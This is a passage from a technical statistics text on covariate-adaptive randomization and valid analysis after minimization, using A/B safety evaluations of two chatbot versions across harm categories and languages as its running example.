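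The first sum is the mean unit-level difference among these $n$ prompts, which does not depend on the assignment. The second sum is the noise that the assignment adds. A prompt's average outcome over the two versions, $\bar Y_i$, is 1 if both versions fail on it, ½ if one does and 0 if neither does, so it measures how hard the prompt is. The second sum is positive when B happens to get the harder prompts.

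Each prompt's difficulty consists of the average difficulty of its cell, $m(s)$, and a remainder. The noise splits in the same way:

$$\frac{4}{n}\sum_i \left(T_i - \tfrac12\right)\bar Y_i = \frac{4}{n}\sum_s D(s)\,m(s) + \frac{4}{n}\sum_i \left(T_i - \tfrac12\right)\big(\bar Y_i - m(s_i)\big)$$

The last term depends on which individual prompts within a cell went to which version, so a rule that uses only the labels cannot reduce it. Balancing affects only the term with $D(s)$.

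### After blocks, the ordinary test is too cautious

The ordinary two-sample test divides the raw difference by the unpaired standard error and rejects equality if the result is beyond ±1.96. That standard error includes the noise that uneven cells would add under simple randomization. With blocked assignment, $D(s)$ stays within 1 of zero, and the factor $4/n$ makes its contribution negligible in a large evaluation. The standard error is therefore too large, and the test wrongly rejects equality for two equally safe versions less often than the nominal 5%.

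Bugni and colleagues proved that the ordinary test is conservative under blocks and under the biased coin. In the limit of many units, its false-positive rate is never above the nominal level and is typically below it. The proof needs no outcome model, but it assumes that the units are independent draws from one population and that the target share for B is the same in every cell.

In the earlier example of 2,000 prompts, balancing on difficulty lowered the true standard error from 0.88 to 0.83 points, but the ordinary formula still gives 0.88. The false-positive rate therefore falls from 5% to about 4%. The rate can fall much further when the balanced factors predict the outcome much better than difficulty does here. Bugni and colleagues describe simulations in which it was far below the nominal level.

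A cautious test is risky here because it misses real deteriorations. If B is truly 2.5 points worse, the ordinary test detects this 81% of the time after simple randomization and 83% after exact balancing, but a test with the correct standard error would detect it 85% of the time. *Covariate-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials without Inflated Variances* (Zhang, 2026) shows that balancing even reduces the ordinary test's chance of detection when the true difference is smaller than the ordinary 95% margin, which is 1.72 points in this example. The test detects such a small difference only when chance pushes the observed difference above the margin, and balancing makes this rarer while the margin stays the same.

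### After minimization, the guarantee is gone

Suppose both versions fail on 22% of the Hindi self-harm prompts and on 2% of everything else, perhaps because their safety training covered self-harm mostly in English. With the assignment in the table above, the expected failure rate is 7.12% for B and 6.88% for A. This gap of 0.24 percentage points comes entirely from the cell imbalance, which is typical in size for minimization with 2,000 prompts.

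Suppose instead that self-harm adds 10 points to the failure rate and Hindi adds another 10, so that the four rates are 22%, 12%, 12% and 2%. The same assignment produces no gap, since $6 \times 22 - 6 \times 12 - 6 \times 12 + 6 \times 2 = 0$. Zhai and Hu proved more generally that minimization removes the noise from effects that add up across factors, and that the remaining noise comes from interactions, meaning combinations with higher or lower failure rates than their separate factors would suggest.

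Interactions are hard to rule out for failure rates. If the base rate is 2% and self-harm and Hindi each triple it, prompts with one of these features fail 6% of the time and prompts with both fail 18% of the time, whereas effects that added in percentage points would give 10%. A failure confined to one harm category in one language, which is a kind that evaluators look for, always involves an interaction.

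With 120 cells, a single combination holds only about 17 of the 2,000 prompts, but it can still matter. If both versions fail on all 17 and one version receives 4 more of them than the other, the raw difference moves by 0.4 points. Gaps of about 4 within a combination are normal under minimization. Blocks of 4 would have limited the gap to 2.

This does not invalidate the ordinary test as long as the interaction noise is no larger than under simple randomization. The standard error already allows for that much noise, but minimization can produce more.

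### Variance inflation

In the two-by-two layout, a single number captures the interaction noise, the *interaction contrast*:

$$C = D(\text{self-harm, Hindi}) - D(\text{self-harm, English}) - D(\text{other, Hindi}) + D(\text{other, English})$$

It is 24 in the table above. Under simple randomization its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}/2$, or about 22 with 2,000 prompts.

Minimization can push the contrast up within the first few prompts of a run. Suppose the first is a Hindi self-harm prompt and goes to B. If an English self-harm prompt comes next, the program favours A to even out the self-harm row. If a Hindi prompt from the other category comes next, the program favours A to even out the Hindi row. In both cases, assignment to A moves the contrast further in the same direction. Only a second Hindi self-harm prompt would tend to bring it back. The program assigns an English prompt from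 the other category to A or B with equal probability.

Over a long run, the result depends on the probability $p$ of following the score. Zhao and colleagues simulated four equally common cells and found that the contrast varies more than under simple randomization when $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.75, which they call variance inflation, and less when $p$ is 0.8 or higher. Tao and Zhang reran the example with 100 and 800 units and values of $p$ from 0.55 to 0.9, repeating each setting 50,000 times. The standard deviation was higher than under simple randomization at every value up to 0.75 and lower from 0.8 upward.

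The recommended range of 0.8 to 0.9 therefore avoids inflation in this example, but lowering $p$ to 0.7 to make assignments harder to guess causes it. The threshold may differ in other layouts. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an open question which conditions guarantee no inflation. Zhai and Hu found that, in a version of minimization with four groups, the variance of the interaction contrast was about 3% higher than under simple randomization.

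### How many extra false positives?

In a 2015 guideline that Tao and Zhang quote, the European Medicines Agency warned that after minimization "conventional statistical methods do not always control the Type I error" (false positives). According to *Fast Power Evaluation under Biased-Coin Minimization* (2026), regulators emphasize planning the analysis in advance and accounting for the assignment rule in it.

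The measured effect is small. Zhao and colleagues built a case meant to bring it out, with $p$ at 0.6 and survival times that depended only on whether the levels of the two factors matched, which is a pure interaction. They applied a standard survival test that included only one of the two factors, and repeated each simulated trial 400,000 times:

| Patients | False positives at the nominal 5% level |
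|---|---|
| 200 | 6.25% |
| 500 | 5.70% |
| 2,000 | 5.43% |
| 5,000 | 5.38% |
| 10,000 | 5.25% |

The theoretical limit is 5.29%. The larger excess at 200 patients probably comes partly from the test's own small-sample error, since the same test had rates of 5.5% and 5.7% at that size in two scenarios where its outcome model was correct. Most scenarios showed the opposite problem, too few false positives. Across five scenarios and three trial sizes, all with minimization, the plain log-rank test, which compares survival without using the factors, had false-positive rates between 1.6% and 4.5%. A version that compared patients only within cells had rates between 4.9% and 5.2%.

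These figures are for survival tests, but the decomposition above gives the effect for failure rates. In the least favourable pattern, both versions fail on 22% of Hindi self-harm prompts and of English prompts that are not about self-harm, and on 2% of the rest. Differences between cells account for 9.5% of the variance that the ordinary test allows for, and all of that is interaction. Even if minimization made the contrast's variance 10% larger than simple randomization does, the total variance would rise by only 1%, and the false-positive rate would go from 5% to 5.1%.

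A failure mode confined to one combination of language and topic is less of a threat. If only Hindi self-harm prompts fail at 22%, then self-harm prompts and Hindi prompts overall also fail more often than the rest. Minimization removes the noise from both of these effects, and each contributes as much noise as the interaction, which minimization leaves unbalanced. The ordinary test is therefore still conservative, with a false positive rate of about 4%.

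The margin is smaller with 120 cells, where only about 13% of the noise from one bad cell belongs to separate factors. If the inflation is the same in all directions, the interaction noise would have to be about 16% above its level under simple randomization before the ordinary test became too lenient. Zhao and colleagues and Tao and Zhang looked for inflation only in the two-by-two layout, so their figures cannot rule this out. For an equal split with $p$ at 0.8 or more, though, the ordinary test's loss of power is a greater concern than extra false alarms.

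### When the new version gets a small share

If B's target share of live traffic is $\pi$, say 20%, the imbalance in a cell is the number of its units that went to B minus the number that should have:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i \text{ in } s} (T_i - \pi)$$

With an equal split, swapping the labels A and B in any possible run gives another run that is equally likely. A surplus for B in a cell is therefore as likely as an equal surplus for A, so the average imbalance in each cell is zero. An 80:20 split lacks this symmetry, so the average imbalance can differ from zero.

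The usual extension of minimization to unequal splits scores each choice by how far it would leave the rows from their targets. Sending a prompt to B raises B's count relative to its target by 0.8 in each of the prompt's rows, while sending it to A lowers that figure by 0.2. The score therefore favours A when all rows are on target. With squared imbalances and equal weights, it favours B only when B's average shortfall in the prompt's rows is more than 0.3 prompts. If the program follows the score with probability 0.9, every prompt has either a 90% or a 10% chance of going to B, apart from ties. The corrections make these chances average out to 20% in every row, but they may not average 20% in every cell.

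A cell's share can thus settle away from the target however many units arrive. Fang and Ma (2026), in *A General (Non-Markovian) Framework for Covariate Adaptive Randomization*, call this the shift problem and credit its discovery to Liu, Hu and Ma, who came across it in simulations published in 2025. Fang and Ma measured it for minimization with a target of two thirds for one group, two factors with two and three levels, and unequally common cells. One of the rarer cells, with 1 in 13 units, ended up with too many units in that group:

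| Units in all | Units in the cell | Average surplus | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| 400 | 31 | 0.57 | 1.85 |
| 800 | 62 | 1.11 | 2.60 |
| 1,600 | 123 | 2.21 | 3.68 |
| 3,200 | 246 | 4.30 | 5.23 |

The surplus grows in proportion to the number of units, so the cell's share stays at about 68.4% instead of 66.7%. The chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of units, and the surplus exceeds it from about 4,700 units. These figures are for absolute differences; with squared differences, the surplus was about a third smaller.

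This biases the raw difference. When both versions have the same failure rates, uneven cells add $\frac{1}{n\pi(1-\pi)}\sum_s D(s)\,m(s)$ to it, which is the earlier formula with $\pi$ in place of one half. Suppose the cell in the table has a failure rate of 22%, every other cell has 2%, and B is the version with the two-thirds share. B will then look 0.12 points worse than A on average. With 3,200 units the standard error is 0.69 points, so the bias hardly matters, and the false-positive rate is about 5.3%. With 320,000 units, which is not an unusual number of conversations for a popular chatbot, the standard error is 0.07 points but the bias is still 0.12. The ordinary test would then report a difference between two equally safe versions about 40% of the time.

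Tao and Zhang found the same kind of drift at targets of two thirds and four fifths, in simulations of up to 12,800 units. The drift can be much larger when the rule balances the averages of continuous measurements instead of counts at factor levels. Fang and Ma used such a rule, with a two-thirds target, to reassign the 681 patients of a depression trial, balancing on age and two clinical scores. The averages came out even, but the average imbalance in the square of another depression score was 2.4 times its standard deviation. An evaluator who balanced average prompt length this way could assign too many of the very long prompts to one version.

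Permuted blocks avoid the problem because a block of five with four A's and one B keeps every cell close to 80:20. Tossing an 80:20 coin for each unit also avoids it, but allows larger chance imbalances. The shift also distorts tests that re-run the assignment rule, because the differences from the re-runs no longer centre on zero.

### Repaired versions of minimization

With an equal split, the smallest change is to add a row for the cell itself to the minimization table. Zhao and colleagues note that the cell imbalances then stop growing with the square root of the number of units. But this result applies to long runs, so it guarantees little for a cell that will hold only 17 prompts.

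Tao and Zhang propose a rule that corrects one row at a time and also works for unequal splits. It needs B's target share $\pi$ and a probability $\rho$ that is larger than $\pi$ but smaller than both 1 and $2\pi$.

1. Assign the first prompt to B with probability $\pi$.
2. Before looking at the next prompt's labels, find the row with the largest imbalance in either direction. Break ties at random.
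3. If the next prompt belongs to that row, assign it to B with probability $\rho$ if the row has too few B's, and with probability $2\pi - \rho$ if it has too many.
4. If the prompt does not belong to that row, assign it to B with probability $\pi$.
5. Update the rows and return to step 2.

For an equal split with $\rho = 0.9$, the chance of assigning a prompt to B is 90%, 10% or 50%. If B's share is 20%, $\rho$ could be 0.35, which makes the chance 35%, 5% or 20%.

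No cell can drift, by an argument like the one Fang and Ma use for their own rule. Over a long run, a cell's average departure from the target is a sum of contributions, one from each of its rows. Marginal balance requires these departures to average zero along every row, and a sum of this form can do that only if it is zero in every cell. Tao and Zhang also prove that the long-run noise from any characteristic, recorded or not, is no larger than under simple randomization. The proof again assumes that the units are independent draws from one population.

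The tradeoff is somewhat looser marginal balance. In the simulations with two factors, the standard deviation of a row's imbalance rose from about 0.5 with ordinary minimization to about 0.77 with an equal split and about 1.15 with a two-thirds target. In the HIV trial, which had four factors, it rose from about 0.7 to about 1.75 with an equal split, compared with 2.8 to 15.2 under simple randomization. For 2,000 prompts and a row whose failure rate is 20 points higher than the rest, an imbalance of 1.75 moves the raw difference by 0.07 points, and an imbalance of 0.7 moves it by 0.03. Both shifts are much smaller than the standard error of 0.88 points.

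Zhang keeps the idea of adding up the prompt's row imbalances but makes the correction weaker as the experiment grows. For an equal split, the chance of B can be

$$P(T_n = 1) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sum_j w_j D_j}{(n-1)^{\gamma}}\right)$$

where $D_j$ is the imbalance in the prompt's row for factor $j$, $w_j$ is the factor's weight, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\gamma$ is a number from 0.5 up to but not including 1. If the row imbalances add up to 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the chance of B is 34% after 100 prompts and 48% after 10,000. For unequal splits, Zhang shifts the curve so that the chance equals the target when the rows are even.

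This rule also prevents the shift and the variance inflation, and Zhang proves that the ordinary test is valid, though conservative, under a version of it. The marginal balance is weaker than with Tao and Zhang's rule because the row imbalances keep growing. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, they roughly triple between 100 and 10,000 units, whereas under simple randomization they would grow tenfold. Fang and Ma's rule also removes the shift, but Tao and Zhang point out that nobody has proved it prevents variance inflation.

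An evaluator who has already assigned the prompts by ordinary minimization can instead adjust for the cell imbalances in the analysis. The evaluator compares the two versions within each cell, then averages the results, weighting each cell by its share of all prompts.

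## A category-weighted comparison that stays valid after minimization

As a formula, this *cell-weighted estimator* is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{cell}} = \sum_s \frac{n(s)}{n}\,\Big[\hat p_B(s) - \hat p_A(s)\Big]$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of prompts in cell $s$, $n$ is the total number of prompts, and $\hat p_A(s)$ and $\hat p_B(s)$ are the two versions' observed failure rates in the cell.

In the earlier two-by-two example, B looked worse in the raw difference because it received more of the Hindi self-harm prompts. But within that cell, each model's expected failure rate is 22%, whether it receives 256 prompts or 244. The expected difference is zero in every cell, so the expected weighted average of the differences is also zero.

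Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2019) obtained this estimator in *Inference under covariate-adaptive randomization with multiple treatments*, a sequel to their article on the ordinary test. They used a regression with a separate term for every combination of cell and treatment. Ye, Yi and Shao wanted a comparison that works after minimization without an outcome model, and they reached the same estimator through survey sampling.

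### The three conditions

Their proof needs three conditions. Here $S_i$ is the cell of unit $i$, and $W_i$ is everything recorded about the unit before its assignment.

- C1: The units are independent draws from one population. In symbols, the combinations $(Y_i(A), Y_i(B), W_i)$ are independent and identically distributed.
- C2: Given the cells, the assignments are independent of the potential outcomes: $(T_1,\dots,T_n) \perp (Y_i(A), Y_i(B), W_i)_{i=1}^{n} \mid S_1,\dots,S_n$.
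- C3: There are finitely many cells, every unit has the same overall chance $\pi$ of going to B, and B's share of each cell approaches $\pi$ as units accumulate: $D(s)/n(s) \to 0$ in probability for every $s$.

C1 is the hardest condition to satisfy in AI evaluations, because prompts are often variations of one another and the mix of traffic changes over time.

C2 holds whenever a program assigns prompts using only their labels and random numbers. The prompts in a cell can differ widely in difficulty, as long as the program has no information about those differences.

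C3 is a weak requirement, because it lets the imbalance $D(s)$ grow as long as the cell grows faster. Under minimization with an equal split, the imbalance grows with the square root of the cell size, so an imbalance of 6 in a cell of 500 corresponds to one of 60 in a cell of 50,000, and B's share falls from 51.2% to 50.1%. The variance inflation that minimization can cause makes these imbalances somewhat larger but does not change how fast they grow, so C3 still holds.

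### Why the limit is the same for every assignment rule

Let $p_A(s)$ and $p_B(s)$ be the true failure rates in cell $s$, and let $\delta(s) = p_B(s) - p_A(s)$. Ye, Yi and Shao split the estimator's error into two parts, $\hat\Delta_{\text{cell}} - \Delta = U + V$, with

$$U = \sum_s \frac{n(s)}{n}\Big[\hat p_B(s) - \hat p_A(s) - \delta(s)\Big], \qquad V = \sum_s \frac{n(s)}{n}\,\delta(s) - \Delta$$

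$U$ is the noise within cells, which arises because the observed rates differ from the true ones. $V$ is the noise in the cell sizes. For example, $V$ is positive if B is worse only on self-harm and this batch happens to contain a larger share of self-harm prompts than the population does.

$V$ is the average of $\delta(S_i)$ over all units, minus $\Delta$, so it does not depend on the assignment. Under C1 the terms $\delta(S_i)$ are independent, so by the central limit theorem $V$ is approximately normal for large $n$. Its variance is $\sigma_V^2/n$, where $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of $\delta(S)$ across the population.

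$U$ is harder because minimization makes each assignment depend on all the earlier ones, so the verdicts in group B are not a simple random sample. The proof gets around this by treating the labels and assignments as fixed:

1. By C2, the assignments reveal nothing about a unit's difficulty beyond what its cell reveals. The $n_B(s)$ units of cell $s$ that went to B therefore each fail with probability $p_B(s)$, and the $n_A(s)$ units that went to A would each have failed under A with probability $p_A(s)$.
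2. By C1, the verdicts are independent. $U$ therefore has mean zero and the variance

$$\text{var}(U \mid \text{labels, assignments}) = \sum_s \left(\frac{n(s)}{n}\right)^2\left[\frac{p_A(s)(1-p_A(s))}{n_A(s)} + \frac{p_B(s)(1-p_B(s))}{n_B(s)}\right]$$

3. As long as both counts in every cell keep growing, no single verdict dominates the sum, and the central limit theorem makes $U$ approximately normal.
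4. By C3, $n_B(s)$ is close to $\pi\,n(s)$ in a large evaluation. The variance of $\sqrt{n}\,U$ then approaches a fixed number, where $P(s)$ is the cell's share of the population:

$$\sigma_U^2 = \sum_s P(s)\left[\frac{p_A(s)(1-p_A(s))}{1-\pi} + \frac{p_B(s)(1-p_B(s))}{\pi}\right]$$

5. This number does not depend on which assignments came up, so the result also holds when the assignments vary from run to run.

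$U$ has mean zero for any given set of labels, and $V$ depends only on the labels, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(\hat\Delta_{\text{cell}} - \Delta\big) \;\to\; N\big(0,\ \sigma_U^2 + \sigma_V^2\big)$$

The assignment rule affects the standard error only through the counts $n_A(s)$ and $n_B(s)$, which C3 makes nearly the same for every rule. The dependence that minimization creates between cells does not matter, because step 1 has already fixed the assignments. The same standard error therefore applies to blocks, the biased coin, minimization and simple randomization.

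This also means that in a large evaluation, balancing the assignment adds almost nothing to the precision of the cell-weighted estimator. Bugni and colleagues simulated four situations with 500 units in ten cells. The test based on this estimator detected a true difference 82%, 76%, 81% and 79% of the time after simple randomization, and 82%, 75%, 81% and 79% of the time after block randomization. If simple randomization splits a cell of 40 prompts 26 to 14, the variance of that cell's comparison is 10% larger than after a 20 to 20 split. Balancing is more useful in small cells, where simple randomization can leave one version with hardly any prompts.

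### Estimating the standard error

Ye, Yi and Shao estimate the two variances by putting observed values in place of the unknown ones. For verdicts of 0 or 1 this gives

$$\hat\sigma_U^2 = \sum_s \frac{n(s)}{n}\left[\frac{\hat p_A(s)(1-\hat p_A(s))}{1-\pi} + \frac{\hat p_B(s)(1-\hat p_B(s))}{\pi}\right]$$

$$\hat\sigma_V^2 = \sum_s \frac{n(s)}{n}\Big[\hat p_B(s) - \hat p_A(s)\Big]^2 - \hat\Delta_{\text{cell}}^2$$

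and the standard error is $\sqrt{(\hat\sigma_U^2 + \hat\sigma_V^2)/n}$. (They use the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of units. The difference is tiny except in small cells.) Their R package, RobinCar, does the calculation, as does a Stata package from Bugni and colleagues.

An evaluator who gets the estimate from ordinary regression software should not use the standard error it reports, because Bugni and colleagues proved that the usual robust standard error captures $U$ but omits $V$. In their simulations, the omission raised the false-positive rate to as much as 31% when the treatment helped in some cells and harmed in others. With $V$ included, the rate stayed between 4.5% and 6%. A textbook by Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin also gives the variance without $V$. Bugni and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible if the textbook's formula applies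 to cell sizes fixed in advance, since $V$ comes entirely from random cell sizes.

For rare failures, $V$ is usually small. Suppose two categories are equally common, A fails on 12% of prompts in the first and 2% in the second, and B does the reverse. Even with this drastic change in behaviour, $V$ contributes only 4% of the total variance when prompts are split equally between A and B. Leaving it out would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.5%.

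### An example with three harm categories

Suppose an evaluator divides 4,000 prompts from three harm categories equally between the versions:

| Category | Prompts | A's failures | B's failures | A's rate | B's rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.5 |
| Self-harm | 1,200 | 30 of 600 | 18 of 600 | 5.0% | 3.0% | −2.0 |
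| Weapons | 800 | 40 of 400 | 48 of 400 | 10.0% | 12.0% | +2.0 |

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is $0.5 \times (-0.5) + 0.3 \times (-2.0) + 0.2 \times 2.0 = -0.45$ points, so B appears slightly safer.

With $\pi = 1/2$, the three categories contribute 0.0344, 0.0460 and 0.0782 to $\hat\sigma_U^2$, for a total of 0.1586. About half of this comes from weapons, although that category contains only a fifth of the prompts. $\hat\sigma_V^2$ is only 0.0002. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.1588/4000}$, or 0.63 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.68 to +0.78 points. The data are therefore compatible with B being more than 1.5 points safer or about 0.75 points less safe.

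If the evaluator ignores the categories, the difference is also −0.45 points, because A failed on 90 of its 2,000 prompts and B on 81 of its 2,000. The ordinary standard error of this raw difference is 0.64 points. Taking account of the categories reduces it by only 0.01 points, about the same reduction as using 3% more prompts.

The gain is small because failures are rare. With an equal split, using the cells reduces the variance (times $n$) by the variance across cells of $p_A(s) + p_B(s)$. Here the sums are 3.5%, 8% and 22%, and their variance is only 0.005, compared with a total of 0.164. If both versions had failed on 10%, 50% and 90% of the prompts in the three categories, using the cells would have reduced the standard error from 1.53 to 1.17 points. When failures are rare, the main reason to use the cell-weighted estimator is that it stays valid after minimization.

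It also estimates only an average, and the figure of −0.45 does not show that B did 2 points worse on weapons. That difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance, but it could also be real. An evaluator who would not accept worse results on weapons in exchange for better results on self-harm should also report the categories separately.

### When a cell's share misses the target

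Ye, Yi and Shao state that minimization satisfies C3 for any target share. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) repeats this, and *COADVISE* (2025), which proposes a way to choose adjustment characteristics, also assumes that minimization gives every cell the same share. Minimization does satisfy C3 when the split is equal, but the shift problem can make it violate C3 when the split is unequal.

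The estimator survives this, although the formula for its standard error needs a change. What follows is a derivation from the proof above and not a theorem that Ye, Yi and Shao state. Steps 1 to 3 never use C3. Even if B gets 68.4% of a cell instead of 66.7%, C2 ensures that these prompts are no harder than the others in the cell, so both observed rates still centre on the true ones. C3 enters only in step 4, where it replaces the actual counts with the target shares. The evaluator can skip that replacement and use the actual counts:

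$$SE^2 = \sum_s \left(\frac{n(s)}{n}\right)^2\left[\frac{\hat p_A(s)(1-\hat p_A(s))}{n_A(s)} + \frac{\hat p_B(s)(1-\hat p_B(s))}{n_B(s)}\right] + \frac{\hat\sigma_V^2}{n}$$

The 2019 article by Bugni and colleagues supports this. They keep C1 and C2 but allow each cell its own target share $\pi(s)$, and their limiting variance is the one above with $\pi(s)$ in place of $\pi$. They had in mind shares that the experimenter chooses, but their theorem requires only that each share settles at some number strictly between 0 and 1. Fang and Ma show that the shift is a case of this. Their proof that the shares settle covers rules that balance continuous measurements. For minimization on categories, the evidence from Fang and Ma and from Tao and Zhang comes from simulations.

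In practice the correction for the shift is small. In the cell with a share of 68.4%, the target-share formula understates the standard error by 1.4%, and that cell holds only 1 in 13 units. This may be why Ye, Yi and Shao saw no problem in their simulations of minimization with a 1:2 split. The choice of estimator matters far more. In the earlier example with 320,000 conversations, the cell-weighted estimator would lower the false-positive rate from about 40% to about 5%, because the shift does not bias it.

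Actual counts matter more when the shares differ on purpose. Suppose an operator is wary of the new version and gives B half of the harassment and self-harm prompts but only 10% of the weapons prompts. If the failure rates in the table above are the true ones, three common analyses would on average give these results:

| Analysis | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|
| Raw difference | −2.72 |
| Regression with one term per category and one for the version | −0.81 |
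| Cell-weighted estimator | −0.45 |

The raw difference makes B look much safer because B received few of the hardest prompts. The regression compares the versions within categories, but it weights each category by $n(s)$ times A's share times B's share. This weighting suits the regression's assumption that the difference is the same in every category, but it reduces the weight of weapons, where B is worse, from 20% to 8%. Only the cell-weighted estimator gives the average difference.

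The standard error rises from 0.63 to 0.88 points, because B's rate on weapons is now estimated from 80 prompts. An evaluator who put B's overall share of 42% into the target-share formula would still get about 0.63, and the resulting test would have a false-positive rate of about 16%.

Bugni and colleagues simulated a similar design, with shares between 20% and 80% across ten cells. The test based on the cell-weighted estimator had a false-positive rate between 5.4% and 6.7%. For the regression with a single treatment term, the rate reached 67% in the worst case.

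### Adjusting for prompt length or a reference model's score

Two prompts with the same labels can still differ greatly in difficulty, and chance decides which version gets the harder one. The evaluator may have another measurement that predicts failure, such as the prompt's length or the share of ten attempts on which an older reference model failed. The analysis can then correct for the part of this luck that the measurement reveals. Ye, Yi and Shao do this within each cell:

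$$\hat p_B^{\,\text{adj}}(s) = \hat p_B(s) - b_B(s)\,\big[\bar x_B(s) - \bar x(s)\big]$$

Here $\bar x_B(s)$ is the average measurement among the cell's prompts that went to B, $\bar x(s)$ is the average over the whole cell, and $b_B(s)$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to B's verdicts. The formula for A has the same form but uses A's own slope.

Suppose the reference model failed on 11% of its attempts at the weapons prompts, but on 12% for the half assigned to B and 10% for the half assigned to A. If both slopes are 0.5, the adjustment lowers B's failure rate from 12.0% to 11.5% and raises A's from 10.0% to 10.5%. Half of the apparent 2-point deterioration came from B being randomly assigned harder prompts, and the overall estimate changes from −0.45 to −0.65.

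The comparison stays valid even though a straight line doesn't describe a verdict of 0 or 1 very well. The average measurement for B's prompts differs from that of the whole cell only by chance, so the bracket averages zero over many assignments. In a large evaluation, a poor slope misses a chance to reduce noise but doesn't introduce bias. Like the balancing factors, the measurement must be fixed before the response, so it can be prompt length but not response length.

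With an equal split and similar slopes in both versions, the adjustment multiplies the within-cell variance by $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the measurement and the verdict within cells. A reference score with a correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error in the example from 0.63 to 0.55 points. Prompt length with a correlation of 0.1 would leave it at 0.63. Having both versions answer the same prompts is still better. For the same number of responses, a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts halves the variance, while adjusting for a measurement with a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of it.

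Such adjustment can also recover what an evaluator loses by cutting a measurement into bands for the assignment. Zhao and Hu (2026), in *Discretization in covariate-adaptive randomization*, cite a review of trials from 2022 in which 32 trials had cut continuous measurements into groups, almost always two. None adjusted for the original measurement in the analysis. Zhao and Hu generally recommend using bands for the assignment and both the bands and the exact values in the analysis. Balancing the exact values during assignment can be worse than simple randomization. In one of their examples, balancing the sum of a normally distributed measurement makes the imbalance of a related characteristic 57% more variable.

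The simulations by Ye, Yi and Shao show how much information the bands discard. In one setting with 500 units split equally, the plain cell-weighted estimator had a chance error (standard deviation over repeated experiments) of 0.198 when the assignment did not use a strongly predictive measurement, 0.149 when it used two bands of that measurement and 0.114 when it used four. Adjusting for the exact measurement reduced the error to about 0.09 in all three cases.

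### When adjustment makes the comparison worse

Many analysts fit one slope for both versions, the default in regression software. With an unequal split, this can increase the noise. The table gives the chance error of the three estimators in selected simulations by Ye, Yi and Shao, all with minimization. In the rows marked "opposite", the outcome rises with the measurement under one treatment and falls with it under the other.

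| Units | Cells | Split | Slopes | No adjustment | Common slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1:1 | same | 0.198 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 2 | 1:1 | opposite | 0.221 | 0.222 | 0.221 |
| 500 | 2 | 1:2 | opposite | 0.232 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| 100 | 4 | 1:2 | same | 0.348 | 0.218 | 0.402 |

In the third row, using a common slope loses as much precision as discarding 18% of the units. The smaller group's average measurement varies more by chance, so most of the chance error that needs correcting comes from that group, and the correction should rely mostly on its slope. A common slope is instead closer to the larger group's slope. If the two groups have opposite slopes, the common slope then has the wrong sign and the correction adds to the error. Separate slopes avoid this, and Ye, Yi and Shao proved that in large samples they never do worse than no adjustment.

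The fourth row shows that separate slopes work poorly in small cells. The smallest combination of cell and treatment had about five units on average, and a slope fitted to five points can be very inaccurate. The adjusted estimator had nearly twice the chance error of the common-slope estimator. Its estimated standard error averaged 0.219, little more than half the true value.

Ye, Yi and Shao recommend a common slope for an equal split between two treatments, where it is as precise as separate slopes in large samples and more stable in small ones. They recommend separate slopes otherwise. Ma, Tu and Liu (2020), in *Regression analysis for covariate-adaptive randomization*, give much the same advice for whole regressions. With an equal split, a regression with one term for the version and one per cell is enough, and its usual standard error is valid, including after minimization. In the three-category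 example, this regression would give the same −0.45 and 0.63. With an unequal split, they recommend letting the difference between versions vary by cell and using a corrected standard error, because the usual one can be too small.

Regulators have given conflicting guidance on whether the primary model may let the treatment effect vary with patient characteristics. In *Toward Better Practice of Covariate Adjustment in Analyzing Randomized Clinical Trials*, Ye, Shao and colleagues (2020) quote the European Medicines Agency as saying it should not and the US Food and Drug Administration as saying it may. They favour letting the effect vary, as long as the model includes every factor used in the assignment. Their results also cover the ratio of the two failure rates, which may be easier to interpret when failures are rare. In the three-category example, the ratio is 4.05% to 4.50%, or 0.90.

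An evaluator with many measurements could replace the straight line with a machine-learning program that predicts failures, and correct each version's rate by the difference between the average prediction for its own prompts and the average for all prompts. According to *A General Form of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023), this remains valid even if the predictions are poor. *The RobinCar Family* (2026) notes that under minimization, the variance of such an estimator can depend on unknown properties of the assignment rule, so it may be impossible to estimate. Both papers solve this with joint calibration, which puts the predictions and the balancing factors into a final regression. The standard error for simple randomization is then valid after any of the usual assignment rules.

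With these options, an evaluator could pick the analysis that gives the preferred answer. Ye, Yi and Shao reanalysed a school experiment in Peru in which 219 students saw one of three videos, with blocks within each school grade. For the effect on grades of a doctor's video promoting iron supplements, the unadjusted estimator gave a p-value of 0.048. Adjusting for anaemia at the start of the experiment gave 0.028 with a common slope and 0.015 with separate slopes. All three analyses are legitimate, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the verdicts.

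### How often the intervals contain the true difference

Ye, Yi and Shao also checked whether their 95% intervals contain the true difference 95% of the time. They repeated each simulated experiment 2,000 times, so the measured coverage is uncertain by about one percentage point. With 500 units and minimization, coverage was about 94% to 96% for all three estimators, at splits of 1:1 and 1:2 and with two, four or eight cells. With 100 units, coverage stayed in this range for the estimator without adjustment. It fell to 91% for the estimator with separate slopes in the setting of the table's last row, where the estimated standard error was much too small.

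The outcomes in these simulations were continuous and normally distributed, whereas a failure verdict is 0 or 1, and almost always 0. Ye, Yi and Shao advise having at least ten units of each treatment in every cell. An evaluation with 2,000 prompts in 120 cells has only about eight per version in each cell, which is below even this standard. With a failure rate of 2%, ten prompts produce no failures 82% of the time.

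## Rare failures and small categories

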